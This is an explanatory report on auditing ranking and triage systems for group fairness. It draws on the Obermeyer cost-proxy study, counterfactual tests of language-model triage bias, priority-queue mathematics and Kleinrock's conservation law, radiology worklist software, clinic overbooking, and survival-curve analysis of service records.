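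The visa system was short of trained staff. When travel restrictions ended in late 2021 and early 2022, demand in some countries ran as much as 700% above the Home Office's forecast. By October 2022 officials had started to clear the backlog of non-complex applications, but the complex queue took longer because it needed senior decision makers, who were in short supply. Of the 42 risk profiles that the Home Office gave to inspectors, 41 sent applicants to the complex queue, and these covered 21 nationalities. Each profile combined nationality with other criteria. Some were very broad, and one covered everyone of a certain nationality who applied for a six-month visit at a particular office. Being sent to the complex queue in 2022 probably meant a much longer delay than in an ordinary month.

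### What replaced the VI-SPDAT

Hennepin County, which includes Minneapolis, voted in March 2020 to stop using the questionnaire. The county's *VI-SPDAT will no longer be used* (2020) cites the study by Wilkey and colleagues among its reasons. In December 2020 OrgCode announced that it would phase out the questionnaire. It later said it had no plans for a successor and would leave that to experts in racial and gender equity.

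No single tool has replaced the VI-SPDAT. Fresno and Madera in California commissioned their own, according to the Central Valley Health Policy Institute's *Racial Equity Analysis*. An Oregon planning body developed one in 2022, and Portland State University researchers then evaluated it, according to HRAC's *Coordinated entry tool assessment*. San Diego was still using the VI-SPDAT in January 2025, as the last step in a process that starts by trying to keep people out of the shelter system.

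The designers of these tools can't simply add points for race. HUD's guidance, *COVID-19 Homeless System Response Advancing Racial Equity through Assessments and Prioritization*, rules out using race or any other protected trait as the sole basis for a housing decision. OrgCode says it was advised that including race or gender at all would break fair housing law. Designers can still choose which questions to ask and how to word them. But a new questionnaire changes only the score, and the other five points may stay as they were. Racine's guidance says its new assessment does not change the order of priority for any housing programme.

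### A score that predicted cost instead of illness

The best-known test of a score against need is *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019). It studied commercial software that American hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for extra help, such as more attention from nurses and more appointments. The help was meant for people with complicated illnesses. The software did not deny anyone ordinary care.

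The researchers had records from 2013 to 2015 for 43,539 white and 6,079 black primary care patients at a large teaching hospital. Each year the software scored every patient using the previous year's insurance claims, but not race. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

The researchers also had the patients' medical records, so they could compare the health of black and white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8. Black patients therefore had to be sicker, on average, than white patients to reach the same place in the order.

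The software predicted how much each patient would cost, about equally well for black and white patients. Its designers had used cost as a stand-in for illness, which looks reasonable because sick people generally cost more. But black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The researchers attributed this to poorer access to care and to differences in how doctors treated black patients.

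The researchers then simulated a fairer cut-off, replacing the healthiest white patients above the line with sicker black patients below it until black and white patients at the cut-off were equally ill. This raised the share of black patients among those the hospital identified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also trained three new models on the same data, changing only what each predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions.

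The software's maker repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. Working with the researchers, it tried a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost, and the excess illness among black patients at the same score fell by 84%.

New York's financial and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group, whose Optum business sold the software, within days of the 2019 study's publication. A 2024 federal health department rule barred federally funded health providers from discriminating through tools that support care decisions. It also required them to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, sex, age or similar traits as inputs. That search would have missed the software in the study, which did not use race as an input, but the general ban could still have applied.

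### How to test a score against need

The auditor needs a measure of need that did not come from the score. The number of illnesses worked in the hospital study because the records held it separately from cost. For housing, the measure might be nights on the street or hospital admissions. Whatever the measure, it should be about as complete for one group as for another. Diagnoses can fall short of this because people who seldom see a doctor have unrecorded illnesses. If that was more common among black patients in the 2019 study, the real gap was larger than the researchers measured.

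If the service works, the people who got it first will look less needy a year later, which will make a good score look bad. The auditor can avoid this by measuring need on the day of scoring, or by comparing only people who have not yet had the service.

Need can mean how bad a person's condition is or how much the service would help them, and the person in the worst condition is not always the one it would help most. Tang and colleagues note that it isn't clear whether giving the most intensive housing to those with the highest scores leads to the fewest people returning to homelessness. An organisation may prefer either aim, but the auditor has to know which one it claims to follow.

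Once a measure of need is chosen, the first check is to sort people by score, divide them into perhaps ten equal bands, and compare the groups' average need within each band. If Group B is needier than Group A in every band, the score understates B's need. The 2019 study used essentially this method.

The second check counts *pairwise errors*. The auditor takes one person from each group and sees whether the score put the needier of the two first. Counting separately by which person was needier gives two error rates:

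- error rate against B = pairs in which B is needier but A came first ÷ all pairs in which B is needier
- error rate against A = pairs in which A is needier but B came first ÷ all pairs in which A is needier

Suppose the auditor takes 100 pairs in which the person from B has the greater need, and the score puts the person from A first in 30 of them. In another 100 pairs, the person from A has the greater need, and the score puts the person from B first in 15. Mistakes are then twice as likely when the person from B has the greater need (30% against 15%). The overall error rate, 45 in 200 pairs or 22.5%, does not show this difference.

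If the score had equal error rates and all 200 pairs involved different people, a gap this large would arise by chance in only about one in a hundred audits. In practice the pairs usually overlap, because ten people from each group make 100 pairs. The auditor then has much less evidence than 200 separate pairs would provide, and should estimate the uncertainty by randomly resampling people instead of pairs.

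Pairs of people with similar needs are also harder to order. A score will seldom rank a healthy patient above a dying one, but it may well put two people with similar illnesses in the wrong order. If most pairs on one side of the comparison differ only slightly in need, that side will have more errors even if the score works equally well for both groups. Comparing pairs with similar differences in need solves this. When two people have the same score, the auditor should apply the tie-break that the service uses.

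### When the score is noisier for one group

A score may have more random error for one group because its members have less information on record, move more often or answer questions in a second language. The effect of this error depends on how the score works.

With a simple points total such as the VI-SPDAT, random mistakes make some people's scores too high and others' too low. If one group's scores contain more of these mistakes, more of its members will be at the top or bottom of the list by chance. In the first check, that group will look less needy than the other in the top bands and needier in the bottom ones. If the mistakes only lower a group's scores, as when its members hide their problems from the interviewer, the group will look needier in every band.

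When software that predicts a probability has little information about someone, its estimate is close to the average for people like them. A group it has less information about therefore bunches in the middle of the list, and few of its members reach the top.

An invented clinic has 100 patients in Group A and 100 in Group B, and 20 in each group are urgent. Its software has full records for Group A and incomplete ones for Group B. The table lists the patients in the order the software ranks them.

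| Patients | Predicted chance of being urgent | Number of patients | Number who are urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, strong signs | 90% | 20 | 18 |
| Group B, some signs | 40% | 40 | 16 |
| Group B, few signs | 7% | 60 | 4 |
| Group A, few signs | 2.5% | 80 | 2 |

In the table, 90% of the patients with a 90% score are urgent, and the other scores are equally accurate, so the first check would find nothing wrong. But if the clinic has 20 places this week, they all go to Group A. As a result, 18 of Group A's 20 urgent patients get a place, and none of Group B's 20 urgent patients do.

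Even the count of pairs would mislead an auditor here. When the patient from Group B is urgent and the one from Group A is not, the software gets the order wrong in 40 of 1,600 possible pairs, or 2.5%. When the patient from Group A is the urgent one, it gets 160 wrong, or 10%. Group A appears to be worse off because the count covers the whole list, including the bottom, where Group B's patients with few signs rank above two urgent patients from Group A. With only 20 places, nobody in that part of the list would have been seen.

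A third check avoids the problem by using the service's actual number of places. The auditor calculates the share of each group's urgent patients who got a place. With 20 places, the share is 90% for Group A and zero for Group B. With 60 places, it is 90% and 80%, so a clinic in this position could help Group B by adding places as well as by improving its records.

### Changing only the patient's details

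All these checks need data on what happened to people. An auditor can test a system without such data by giving it the same case twice, changing only a detail such as the patient's sex, and seeing whether the result changes. Researchers have recently tried this with language models that read a patient's notes and suggest an urgency level.

Most of this work uses the Emergency Severity Index, an American scale that runs from level 1, for patients who need immediate life-saving treatment, to level 5, for the least urgent. *From Promising Capability to Pervasive Bias* (2025) rewrote each emergency case in 12 versions, covering every combination of two sexes and six racial groups, because a bias may be stronger for a particular combination, such as Asian women, than for either trait alone. It then ran the versions through models that included GPT-4o and Llama 3.1.

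*EQUITRIAGE* (2026) tested whether five models changed a patient's urgency level when only the patient's gender changed. It set a threshold of 5% of cases in advance to allow for random variation, and all five models exceeded it. DeepSeek-V3.1 changed the level in 12.0% of cases, and in those cases the woman got the less urgent level about 2.15 times as often as the man (margin of error 1.90 to 2.44). Nemotron-3-Super changed the level in 43.8% of cases, three to four times as often as any other model, but its changes leaned only weakly against men.

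These two results need different responses. DeepSeek's pattern would put women behind men with the same symptoms, while Nemotron's would put patients in a largely arbitrary order. An arbitrary order is bad for everyone, but it might produce only a small average gap between men and women. An auditor who reported only that gap would probably rate Nemotron as the fairer model.

*EQUITRIAGE* also compared the models with human triage. The most accurate, Gemini-3-Flash, chose the same level in 44.3% of cases. It put only 1.6% of patients in level 1, compared with 16.8% for the human staff, and moved 78% of the true level 1 cases down to level 2. In a real department, those patients would join a much larger class, and how soon a doctor saw them would depend on the tie-break. This harm would affect men and women alike, so a test that changes only the patient's gender can't detect it.

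*Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) tested ten models on children's emergency cases, using the kind of model that hospitals can run on their own computers to help keep records private. Besides demographic details, it varied social and practical ones, including how the child arrived, earlier visits to the department and how crowded the department was. Crowding is not evidence of how ill a child is, so a model that took it into account would be mixing up need with capacity.

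The study counted changes towards less urgent levels separately from changes towards more urgent ones, because the first kind can leave a sick child waiting and the second mainly takes up staff time. Larger models and models with medical training were not reliably less biased. Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small model that the authors had trained further, was the steadiest in most analyses.

None of these studies followed real patients, so they can't show how long anyone would have waited. A change of level also doesn't show which of the two levels was right. A consistent model isn't necessarily accurate, since a program that put every child in level 3 would never change its answer.

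## How priority rules move waiting time from one group to another

A triage level sets a patient's place in the queue, but the wait also depends on how busy the department is. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, can be used to calculate the average waits under a priority rule from figures that most services already record. An auditor can therefore estimate how a rule will affect two groups before it takes effect.

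### One server and two classes

Suppose a single member of staff (the *server*, in queueing theory) sees people who arrive at random and belong to one of two priority classes. The server takes everyone waiting in the high class before anyone in the low class, follows arrival order within each class, and finishes each job before starting the next. Virtamo's university lecture notes, *Priority queues*, derive the average waits step by step.

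A newcomer to the high class waits first for the server to finish the job in hand. The expected time left on that job is W0, which counts as zero when the server is free. The newcomer then waits for the high-class people who are already in the queue. *Little's law*, a basic result about queues, gives their average number as the rate at which they arrive multiplied by their average wait, W1. Multiplying again by the average length of a job gives the time they will take, ρ1W1, where ρ1 is the part of the load that comes from the high class. Adding the two parts gives the whole wait:

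- W1 = W0 + ρ1W1, so W1 = W0 / (1 − ρ1)

A newcomer to the low class waits for the job in hand and for everyone already in either class. High-class people who turn up later also go in front, and during a wait of W2 they bring ρ1W2 of extra work:

- W2 = W0 + ρ1W1 + ρ2W2 + ρ1W2, so W2 = W0 / ((1 − ρ1)(1 − ρ))

Here ρ2 is the low class's part of the load, and ρ = ρ1 + ρ2 is the whole load. Dividing the second result by the first shows that the low class waits 1 / (1 − ρ) times as long as the high class. At a load of 0.9, it waits ten times as long, however the service divides people between the classes. If the load reaches 1, the low class's queue grows without limit, even while the high class still gets quick service.

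In this worked example, a server handles 10 people an hour, so a job lasts six minutes on average. Job lengths follow an exponential distribution, with many short jobs and a few very long ones. Nine people arrive each hour, so the load is 0.9. Half of the arrivals are high priority.

A newcomer finds the server busy 90% of the time. When it is busy, the job in progress has six minutes left on average, the same as the length of an average job, because people are more likely to arrive during a long job than a short one. The average delay from the job in progress, W0, is therefore 0.9 × 6, or 5.4 minutes. On average, the high class waits 5.4 / 0.55, or 9.8 minutes, and the low class waits 5.4 / (0.55 × 0.1), or 98.2 minutes. If the server took people in arrival order, everyone would wait 54 minutes on average.

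If every job took exactly six minutes, W0 would be 2.7 minutes and all these waits would halve. An auditor using the formulas therefore needs to know both the average job length and how much job lengths vary.

### What one class gains, the other loses

The average of 9.8 and 98.2 is 54, the same as the wait in arrival order. Kleinrock (1965), in *A conservation law for a wide class of queueing disciplines*, proved a general version of this result. Multiply each class's average wait by the load that class brings, add up the results, and the total is the same for every rule in a large family, including arrival order. With two classes:

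- ρ1W1 + ρ2W2 = ρW0 / (1 − ρ)

A server completes a minute of work every minute, whoever is at the front, so reordering the queue doesn't change how much work is left. *On Kleinrock's Theorem*, a note by the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, lists the conditions for this: no server stands idle while somebody waits, the order doesn't affect when people arrive or how long they take to serve, and nobody interrupts a job.

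Lui adds in *Computer System Performance Evaluation* that the plain average wait also stays the same if the order doesn't depend on how long each person takes to serve. When it does, the average can change a great deal. Virtamo's example is the office copying machine, where people let someone with a single page go ahead of someone copying a whole report.

Suppose half the people in the earlier example need two minutes on average and half need ten, which keeps the load at 0.9. Serving people in arrival order now gives an average wait of 78 minutes, because service times vary more. If the server takes the quick cases first, the quick cases wait 9 minutes on average and the slow cases wait 92, which lowers the overall average to 50. If the server takes the slow cases first, the overall average rises to 172.

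A manager could reasonably handle quick cases first for efficiency. But if one group's cases take longer, perhaps because its members need an interpreter, that group will wait longer than if cases were handled in order of arrival.

The law also helps check suppliers' claims. If ranking software appears to have cut the average wait, either it put quick cases first or something else changed, such as the number of staff or the speed of the work.

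### From priority classes to groups

Suppose two groups of equal size use the service in the first example, and their cases take equally long. The software gives priority to 70% of Group A and 30% of Group B. Group A's average wait is 0.7 × 9.8 + 0.3 × 98.2, or 36 minutes, and Group B's is 72. Compared with arrival order, members of A wait 18 minutes less on average and members of B wait 18 minutes more. Unless A's members are in greater need, B's members wait longer because of the software's mistakes.

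The same rule does very little harm when the service is quiet. The table gives average waits in minutes.

| Load | Arrival order | High class | Low class | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 8.0 | 5.2 | 6.8 |
| 0.8 | 24.0 | 8.0 | 40.0 | 17.6 | 30.4 |
| 0.9 | 54.0 | 9.8 | 98.2 | 36.3 | 71.7 |
| 0.95 | 114.0 | 10.9 | 217.1 | 72.7 | 155.3 |

As load rises from 0.5 to 0.95, the gap between the groups' waiting times grows from an unnoticeable 1.6 minutes to 83 minutes. The high-priority group's wait rises by only about seven minutes, so a manager who watches only the urgent cases might not notice the problem.

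Singh and Venkataramani (2022), in *Rationing by Race*, found a more serious effect of scarcity in 107,000 admissions to a large American health system. As its hospitals neared capacity, in-hospital deaths rose among black patients but not among white patients. They regard this as evidence that scarcity leads to rationing by race where discrimination already exists. They measured deaths rather than waits, but their result is another reason to audit the busiest periods separately.

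Waits also depend on the size of the priority class. At a load of 0.9, if 10% of people get priority, they wait 5.9 minutes and everyone else waits 59, about five minutes longer than if everyone were served in arrival order. If 90% get priority, they wait 28 minutes and the remaining 10% wait 284 minutes, nearly five hours. Marking most cases as urgent therefore shortens their waits less and makes the few left out wait much longer.

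A priority rule can also make a small group wait much longer while barely shortening the majority's wait. Suppose Group B makes up a tenth of the people and only 10% of its members get priority, but half of all people still do. Group B then waits 89 minutes on average and Group A waits 50. The rule has added 35 minutes to Group B's average wait and cut Group A's by four.

### Software that moves scans up the list

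Radiology departments now use rules like this. Software examines each scan as it arrives and moves suspected emergencies to the front of the radiologist's list. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has cleared more than 87 such tools.

FDA researchers have built queueing models to predict how much time triage tools save. Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2023) found that a tool saves more time in a busy, short-staffed department (*Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms*). Their model would suit any software that sorts people into two classes, including software in a benefits office.

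A hospital's records later supported the model. In *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time*, Thompson, Fergus and colleagues (2025) studied a tool that flags blood clots in the lung. After the hospital installed it, the average time from scan to first report for patients with a clot fell from 68.9 to 46.7 minutes in working hours. On nights, weekends and holidays it fell only from 44.8 to 42.0 minutes, which could easily be due to chance. The model had predicted savings of 29.6 minutes in working hours and 2.1 minutes at other times. Scans of all kinds reached the radiologists every 2.2 minutes in working hours and every 3.2 minutes at other times.

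The study compared two periods, so other changes at the hospital may have contributed. The researchers dropped 5,327 of 16,579 scans because the scan time staff had entered was later than the report time. They compared times only for patients with a clot, so the study doesn't show who waited longer as a result.

*A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025), also from the FDA, models the patients whom these tools push back in the queue. Its main examples have one radiologist, who takes 30 minutes per scan, and patients with urgent brain conditions, including a blocked large artery and a subdural bleed (one just under the brain's outer covering).

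In the first example, a tool flags blocked arteries but no tool flags bleeds. At a load of 0.8, the tool saves patients with blocked arteries the most time when it wrongly flags about a fifth of the patients it checks who don't have a blockage. Patients with subdural bleeds then wait up to about 15 minutes longer on average than they would in arrival order. If the tool raises more false alarms, that delay grows to about 50 minutes and the saving for blocked arteries shrinks, because each false alarm adds to the load served before the low class (ρ1 in the formulas).

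When the researchers added a second tool, for subdural bleeds, both sets of patients saved time. They then added patients with subarachnoid bleeds, which occur in the space around the brain, but no tool for those bleeds. In the model, subarachnoid bleeds rank as more urgent than subdural ones, though the researchers chose that ranking only for demonstration. The patients with subarachnoid bleeds were significantly delayed.

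The formulas for two classes give a rough estimate of this delay. With the paper's inputs and a load of 0.8, everyone would wait 120 minutes if scans were read in arrival order. If both tools are running and the radiologist finishes each scan before starting the next, patients with subdural bleeds wait about 37 minutes and patients with subarachnoid bleeds about 140. A hospital that evaluated only the two conditions with tools would find much shorter waits for both and miss the longer wait for subarachnoid bleeds.

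The subdural tool also checks the scans of patients with subarachnoid bleeds. When the researchers set it to flag more scans, it flagged some of these patients by mistake, and their wait became shorter instead of longer. Nobody has yet tested the model that includes several tools against real hospital records.

These tools can produce different waits for different groups without using any personal details. A group will wait longer if it has more of the condition that has no tool, or if the tool misses its cases more often. In the FDA example with both tools, a flagged patient waits about 29 minutes and an unflagged one about 147. If a tool caught 95% of Group A's cases and 80% of Group B's, patients with the condition would wait an average of 35 minutes in Group A and 53 in Group B.

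### The patient whom the software misses

A priority rule can shorten the average wait while making the longest waits longer. *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence* (Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues, 2020) showed this in an early simulation of 11,000 days and about a million chest X-rays, using data from a university hospital in Hamburg. The software looked for eight findings and sorted the X-rays by urgency, with a collapsed lung at the top.

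The table gives the time from X-ray to report in minutes.

| Rule | Collapsed lung, average | Collapsed lung, longest | Normal X-ray, average | Normal X-ray, longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival order | 80.1 | 890 | 80.2 | 940 |
| Software sets the order | 35.6 | 1,178 | 113.9 | 2,093 |
| Software plus a maximum wait | 38.5 | 979 | 114.4 | 1,412 |
| Perfect software | 30.3 | 320 | 131.5 | 2,087 |

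Using software to sort X-rays more than halved the average time to report a collapsed lung. But the software missed 18% of collapsed lungs, and a missed patient's X-ray could end up at the back of the queue with the normal ones. The longest time to report a collapsed lung rose from about 15 hours to nearly 20.

The researchers also tried a more cautious setting that missed only 5% of cases of each finding. The longest time for a collapsed lung rose further, to 1,293 minutes. The software wrongly flagged 20% of patients without a collapsed lung, up from 5%, and false alarms rose for most other findings, so a patient it missed probably had more people ahead in the queue.

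The maximum-wait rule worked better. It moved any X-ray that had waited longer than a set limit to the front of the list, whatever the software had found. This added 2.9 minutes to the average time for collapsed lungs and cut the longest time by 199 minutes. Response-time targets in public services are based on a similar idea.

The longest wait in a simulation of this size comes from one patient in about a million, so it is unreliable. An auditor with real service records would get a more reliable comparison from the wait that one person in twenty exceeds. Newer software probably misses fewer collapsed lungs than the 2020 version did. But even with perfect software, people with normal X-rays waited an average of 51 minutes longer than they did in arrival order, because other patients were moved ahead of them.

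### When every class gets faster

In August 2026, a hospital in Singapore reported saving much more time. In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*, Sridharan, Png and colleagues (2026) had eight radiologists report on 1,054 chest X-rays twice. The first time, the radiologists worked in arrival order without AI. After a four-week break, they reported on the same X-rays using AI software that set the order and drafted their reports.

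The table gives the median time from the start of a reading session to the finished report.

| Urgency class | X-rays | Arrival order, no AI | Sorted list and drafted reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 28 | 563 minutes | 19 minutes |
| Urgent | 442 | 700 minutes | 53 minutes |
| Non-urgent | 169 | 684 minutes | 65 minutes |
| Normal | 415 | 672 minutes | 64 minutes |

Waits fell for every class of X-ray, including the normal ones at the back of the queue. Under the conservation law, sorting alone could not have done this, so much of the saving must have come from quicker work. The median time to report on one X-ray fell from two minutes to 32 seconds. The researchers say they can't separate the effects of sorting and drafting because they introduced both together.

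Faster work cuts waits so sharply because it also cuts the load. In the example with six-minute jobs, halving the job time would halve the load to 0.45, and the average wait in arrival order would fall from 54 minutes to about 2.5. Under the priority rule, the low-priority class would wait 3.2 minutes, less than the high-priority class waited before the change.

The effect of the sorting is easier to see in the gap between the urgency classes. In the first session, times did not differ significantly among the four classes. In the second, times for critical X-rays were less than a third of those for normal ones. The times were measured from the start of the radiologist's session, not from when the patient was X-rayed, so they are not the patients' own waits. The study recorded patients' ethnicity but gave times only by urgency class, type of radiologist and number of findings, so it can't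 show whether any ethnic group gained less.

Priority at one stage may also make no difference to the patient's overall wait. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (2026) reports a randomised trial of 93,326 chest X-rays requested by primary care doctors. On randomly chosen days, the software moved suspicious X-rays up the list. The median time from X-ray to CT scan was 53 days with or without priority. Diagnosis of lung cancer took 44 days with priority and 46 without. Most of the delay probably came after the X-ray report, in queues that the software did not reorder. An auditor should therefore measure the time until the patient gets the scan or treatment, as well as the time in the list that the software sorts.

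### Overbooked appointments

The conservation law does not cover a clinic that schedules appointments, because the clinic sets when patients arrive. The clinic can therefore raise or lower their total waiting time by changing the schedule.

The overbooking software that Samorani and colleagues studied made black patients wait longer than others. The clinic's patients were about 60% white and 30% black (Healthcare Brew, *Black patients wait longer to see their doc*), and the data covered about 40,000 appointments (Jercich, *Study: Scheduling systems lead to longer wait times for Black patients*).

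Shanklin and colleagues explain the mechanism with an example of five patients and four half-hour slots between 9:00 and 11:00. Patients A and B, who are not black, are likely to come, while patients C, D and E, who are black, are less likely to. The most efficient timetable books A in the first slot, D and E together in the second, C in the third and B in the last.

Patient A never waits. If D and E both come, one of them waits half an hour, and so does C if C comes. Patient B waits half an hour only if C, D and E all come. If C, D and E each have an even chance of coming, each of them who comes waits 7.5 minutes on average, while B waits 3.75 minutes on average and A doesn't wait.

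Samorani and colleagues tested four ways to close the gap. Shanklin and colleagues report the results, using a measure of efficiency that combines waiting, idle time and overtime.

| Method | Extra wait for black patients | Loss of efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Usual method | about 30% | none |
| Treat every patient as equally likely to come | 0% | 14% |
| Predict without social and economic details | 10% | 4% |
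| Minimise the wait of the individuals expected to wait longest | 8% | 4% |
| Minimise the wait of the racial group expected to wait longest | not significant | 1% |

The second method leaves out details such as zip code, marital status and employment. This doesn't fully close the gap because the software still uses each patient's record of missed appointments, which is also related to race. The predictions get worse too, so the clinic becomes less efficient.

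Samorani and colleagues recommend the last method in the table, which keeps the full predictions and changes only the goal of the scheduling step. The usual goal counts everyone's waiting together, so a timetable can score well even if one group does most of the waiting. The new goal is to minimise the wait of whichever racial group would otherwise wait longest.

This method uses patients' race to set appointments, which some clinics may be reluctant to do even where the law allows it. The figures come from experiments on one clinic's data, so another clinic could find a different trade-off. A clinic that defends the usual method would have to argue that patients who often miss appointments should bear the burden of overbooking, but Shannon Harris, one of the researchers, points out that some patients miss appointments because they have no transport. Efficiency is also a weak defence if closing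 the gap raises costs by only 1%.

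## Measuring differences in waiting from service records

A service's records show how long each person waited, while queueing formulas predict average waits. To compare two groups, an auditor needs to know when each person joined the queue and when they either began service or gave up and left.

### When the clock starts and stops

A service may record several moments that could count as joining the queue or starting service. For planned hospital treatment in England's National Health Service, the *Referral to treatment consultant-led waiting times rules suite* (2022) aims to make each patient's waiting-time clock start and stop "fairly and consistently". NHS England's *Recording and reporting referral to treatment (RTT) waiting times* (2025) has chapters on starting and stopping the clock, and its *Recording and reporting RTT waiting times guidance Accompanying FAQs* (2025) clarifies when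 the clock starts for a patient who missed the first appointment. Such details matter to an audit because if a missed appointment restarts the clock, a group that misses more appointments will have shorter recorded waits, even if its members reach treatment later.

Whether an audit finds a difference in waiting times can depend on which stage of the wait it measures. *Disorderly Queues* (Francetic, Meacock and colleagues, 2024) measured two stages of more than 10 million visits to English emergency departments. Between arrival and first assessment, women waited 14 seconds longer than men with similar conditions, and the wait did not differ significantly between the poorest and richest fifths of neighbourhoods. Between assessment and treatment, women waited about 90 seconds longer than men, and patients from the poorest areas waited about 80 seconds longer than those from the richest. An audit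 that measured only the wait for first assessment would have missed nearly all of these small gaps.

Some recorded times are also wrong. Many of the longest waits in the English data were close to 1,439 minutes, the maximum the system accepts. The researchers assumed these were missing values and dropped the longest 1% of waits. This is sensible when calculating an average, but it can also remove patients who really did wait all day. An auditor who drops records should check whether one group loses more of them than another.

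### People who gave up or are still waiting

A *survival curve* shows the share of people still waiting at each point after they joined. The name comes from medical research, where the curve tracks patients still alive. The standard way to draw one, the Kaplan–Meier method, uses each person's record for as long as it lasts, so it includes the three weeks someone has waited even if they haven't been served yet.

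Suppose 100 people from each of two groups join a queue on the same day, and an auditor looks at the records four weeks later. Everyone in Group A has been served. In Group B, 50 people have been served, 20 have given up and 30 are still waiting. For simplicity, people give up only at the end of a week.

| Week | A served | B served | B gave up | A still waiting | B still waiting, if the auditor keeps only people served | B still waiting, if the auditor keeps everyone |
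|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 20 | 10 | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| 2 | 30 | 15 | 10 | 30% | 30% | 63% |
| 3 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 10% | 10% | 49% |
| 4 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 42% |

An auditor who keeps only the people served finds identical curves and an average wait of two weeks in each group. The last column shows the harm. The service reaches 20 of Group B's 100 members in the first week, so 80% are still waiting. Ten then give up, which leaves 70 at the start of the second week. The service reaches 15 of those 70, so the curve falls to 80% × 55/70, or 63%. The later weeks work the same way. The curve ends at 42%, an estimate of how many would still be waiting if nobody had given up. Only 30 of Group B's 100 members are still in the queue. If service happens at the end of each week, members of Group B wait 2.9 weeks on average within the four weeks, against two weeks for Group A.

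The calculation assumes that the people who gave up had the same prospects as those who stayed. If the software had put them at the back, their waits would have been longer than the curve implies. The auditor should therefore also report, for everyone who joined, the percentage whom the service reached within four weeks (100% of Group A and 50% of Group B) and the percentage who gave up (none of Group A and 20% of Group B). The *log-rank test* checks whether chance could explain the difference between two survival curves.

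The auditor should choose people by the date they joined the queue. A sample of people served in March leaves out anyone who gave up, and a sample of today's waiting list contains too many slow cases, because people who were served quickly have already left it.

Research on waiting often handles people who leave before being served poorly. *Individual Patient Sociodemographic Characteristics Are Associated With Waiting Time to Physician Assessment* (Malmer, Fällman and colleagues, 2025), a large Swedish study, excluded visits with no recorded time to a doctor, which probably removed patients who left before seeing one. *The Implementation Cost of Fairness in Service Policy Selection* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) simulated a call centre and an emergency department and counted the time until someone gave up as that person's wait. By that method, a caller who hangs up after two minutes has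 a two-minute wait, so a group that gives up quickly can look well served.

### Adjusting for urgency

A raw comparison of waits can mislead when one group needs service more urgently than another. Malmer's team studied 1.74 million adult visits to the seven emergency departments in the Stockholm region from 2012 to 2016. Before adjusting for urgency, they found that patients aged 80 or over waited 12% less than those aged 18 to 39. When they compared patients with similar triage priority, complaints and circumstances, the oldest patients waited 7% longer.

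The adjustment made the gap smaller for other groups. Women waited 5% longer than men before it and 1% longer after it. Patients born outside the EU and the Nordic countries waited 9% longer than Swedish-born patients before the adjustment and 6% longer after it. Small gaps can add up, and a woman over 80 who was born outside the EU and had little schooling waited an estimated 16% longer, or about 14 minutes, than a young, highly educated Swedish-born man. Doctors in Stockholm choose their own next patient, usually by priority and then arrival time, and they can see each patient's name, age and sex before they choose.

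If the urgency score is biased, adjusting for it can hide harm. Suppose two groups each have 100 patients, 50 of whom need urgent care. Triage software marks 40 of these patients as urgent in Group A but only 20 in Group B, and it marks nobody else. Patients marked urgent wait 10 minutes and the rest wait 100.

| Patients compared | Average wait, Group A | Average wait, Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
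| Everyone | 64 minutes | 82 minutes | 18 minutes |
| Marked urgent | 10 minutes | 10 minutes | none |
| Not marked urgent | 100 minutes | 100 minutes | none |
| Really urgent | 28 minutes | 64 minutes | 36 minutes |

A comparison adjusted for urgency level uses only the two middle rows and shows no gap, because the software caused the harm before the wait began, when it assigned the urgency levels. The auditor should report the raw gap, the gap within each urgency level, and the gap among people with equal need, using a measure of need that is independent of the score.

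Other adjustments can hide harm in the same way. Average waits in Stockholm ranged from 47 minutes at one hospital to 138 at another. Malmer and colleagues adjusted for hospital, which helps to show whether staff at the same hospital treat patients alike. But if one group mostly lives near a slow hospital, the adjusted figure leaves out the extra wait this causes. They also adjusted for whether the hospital admitted the patient, a decision that comes after the wait and may depend on it.

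### Slips, skips and equal shares

An auditor can check whether staff or software followed a service's rule about who goes next by counting how often people overtake each other. Waiting times alone don't show this. In terms associated with the operations researcher Richard Larson, a person suffers a *slip* when someone who arrived later is served first, and gains a *skip* when served before someone who arrived earlier. Larson (1987) argued in *Perspectives on Queues* that customers can become furious when a service breaks first-come, first-served order, and that their attitude to a queue may depend more on factors like this than on the wait itself.

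Francetic and colleagues give an example with six patients, numbered in order of arrival. Patient 4 sees a doctor after patients 5 and 6 but before patient 2, so she has two slips and one skip. Each slip is another patient's skip, so the queue as a whole has equal numbers of both. If one group has more slips than skips, the rest of the queue has gained at its expense. Where urgent cases rightly go first, the auditor should count only overtaking that breaks the priority rule.

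Slips and skips take no account of how long each job lasts. A person with a two-minute question who goes ahead of you costs you one slip, and so does a person with a two-hour case. *A resource-allocation queueing fairness measure* (2004) introduced a measure that uses both arrival order and service time, and Raz, Levy and Avi-Itzhak (2008), in *Class Treatment in Queueing Systems*, applied it to groups. Under this measure, everyone present is owed an equal share of the service at every moment. If four people are present and one member of staff is working, each person is owed a quarter of that person's time. The measure compares what people got with what they were owed:

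- a person's balance = service received − the total, over the whole visit, of (service being given ÷ number of people present)

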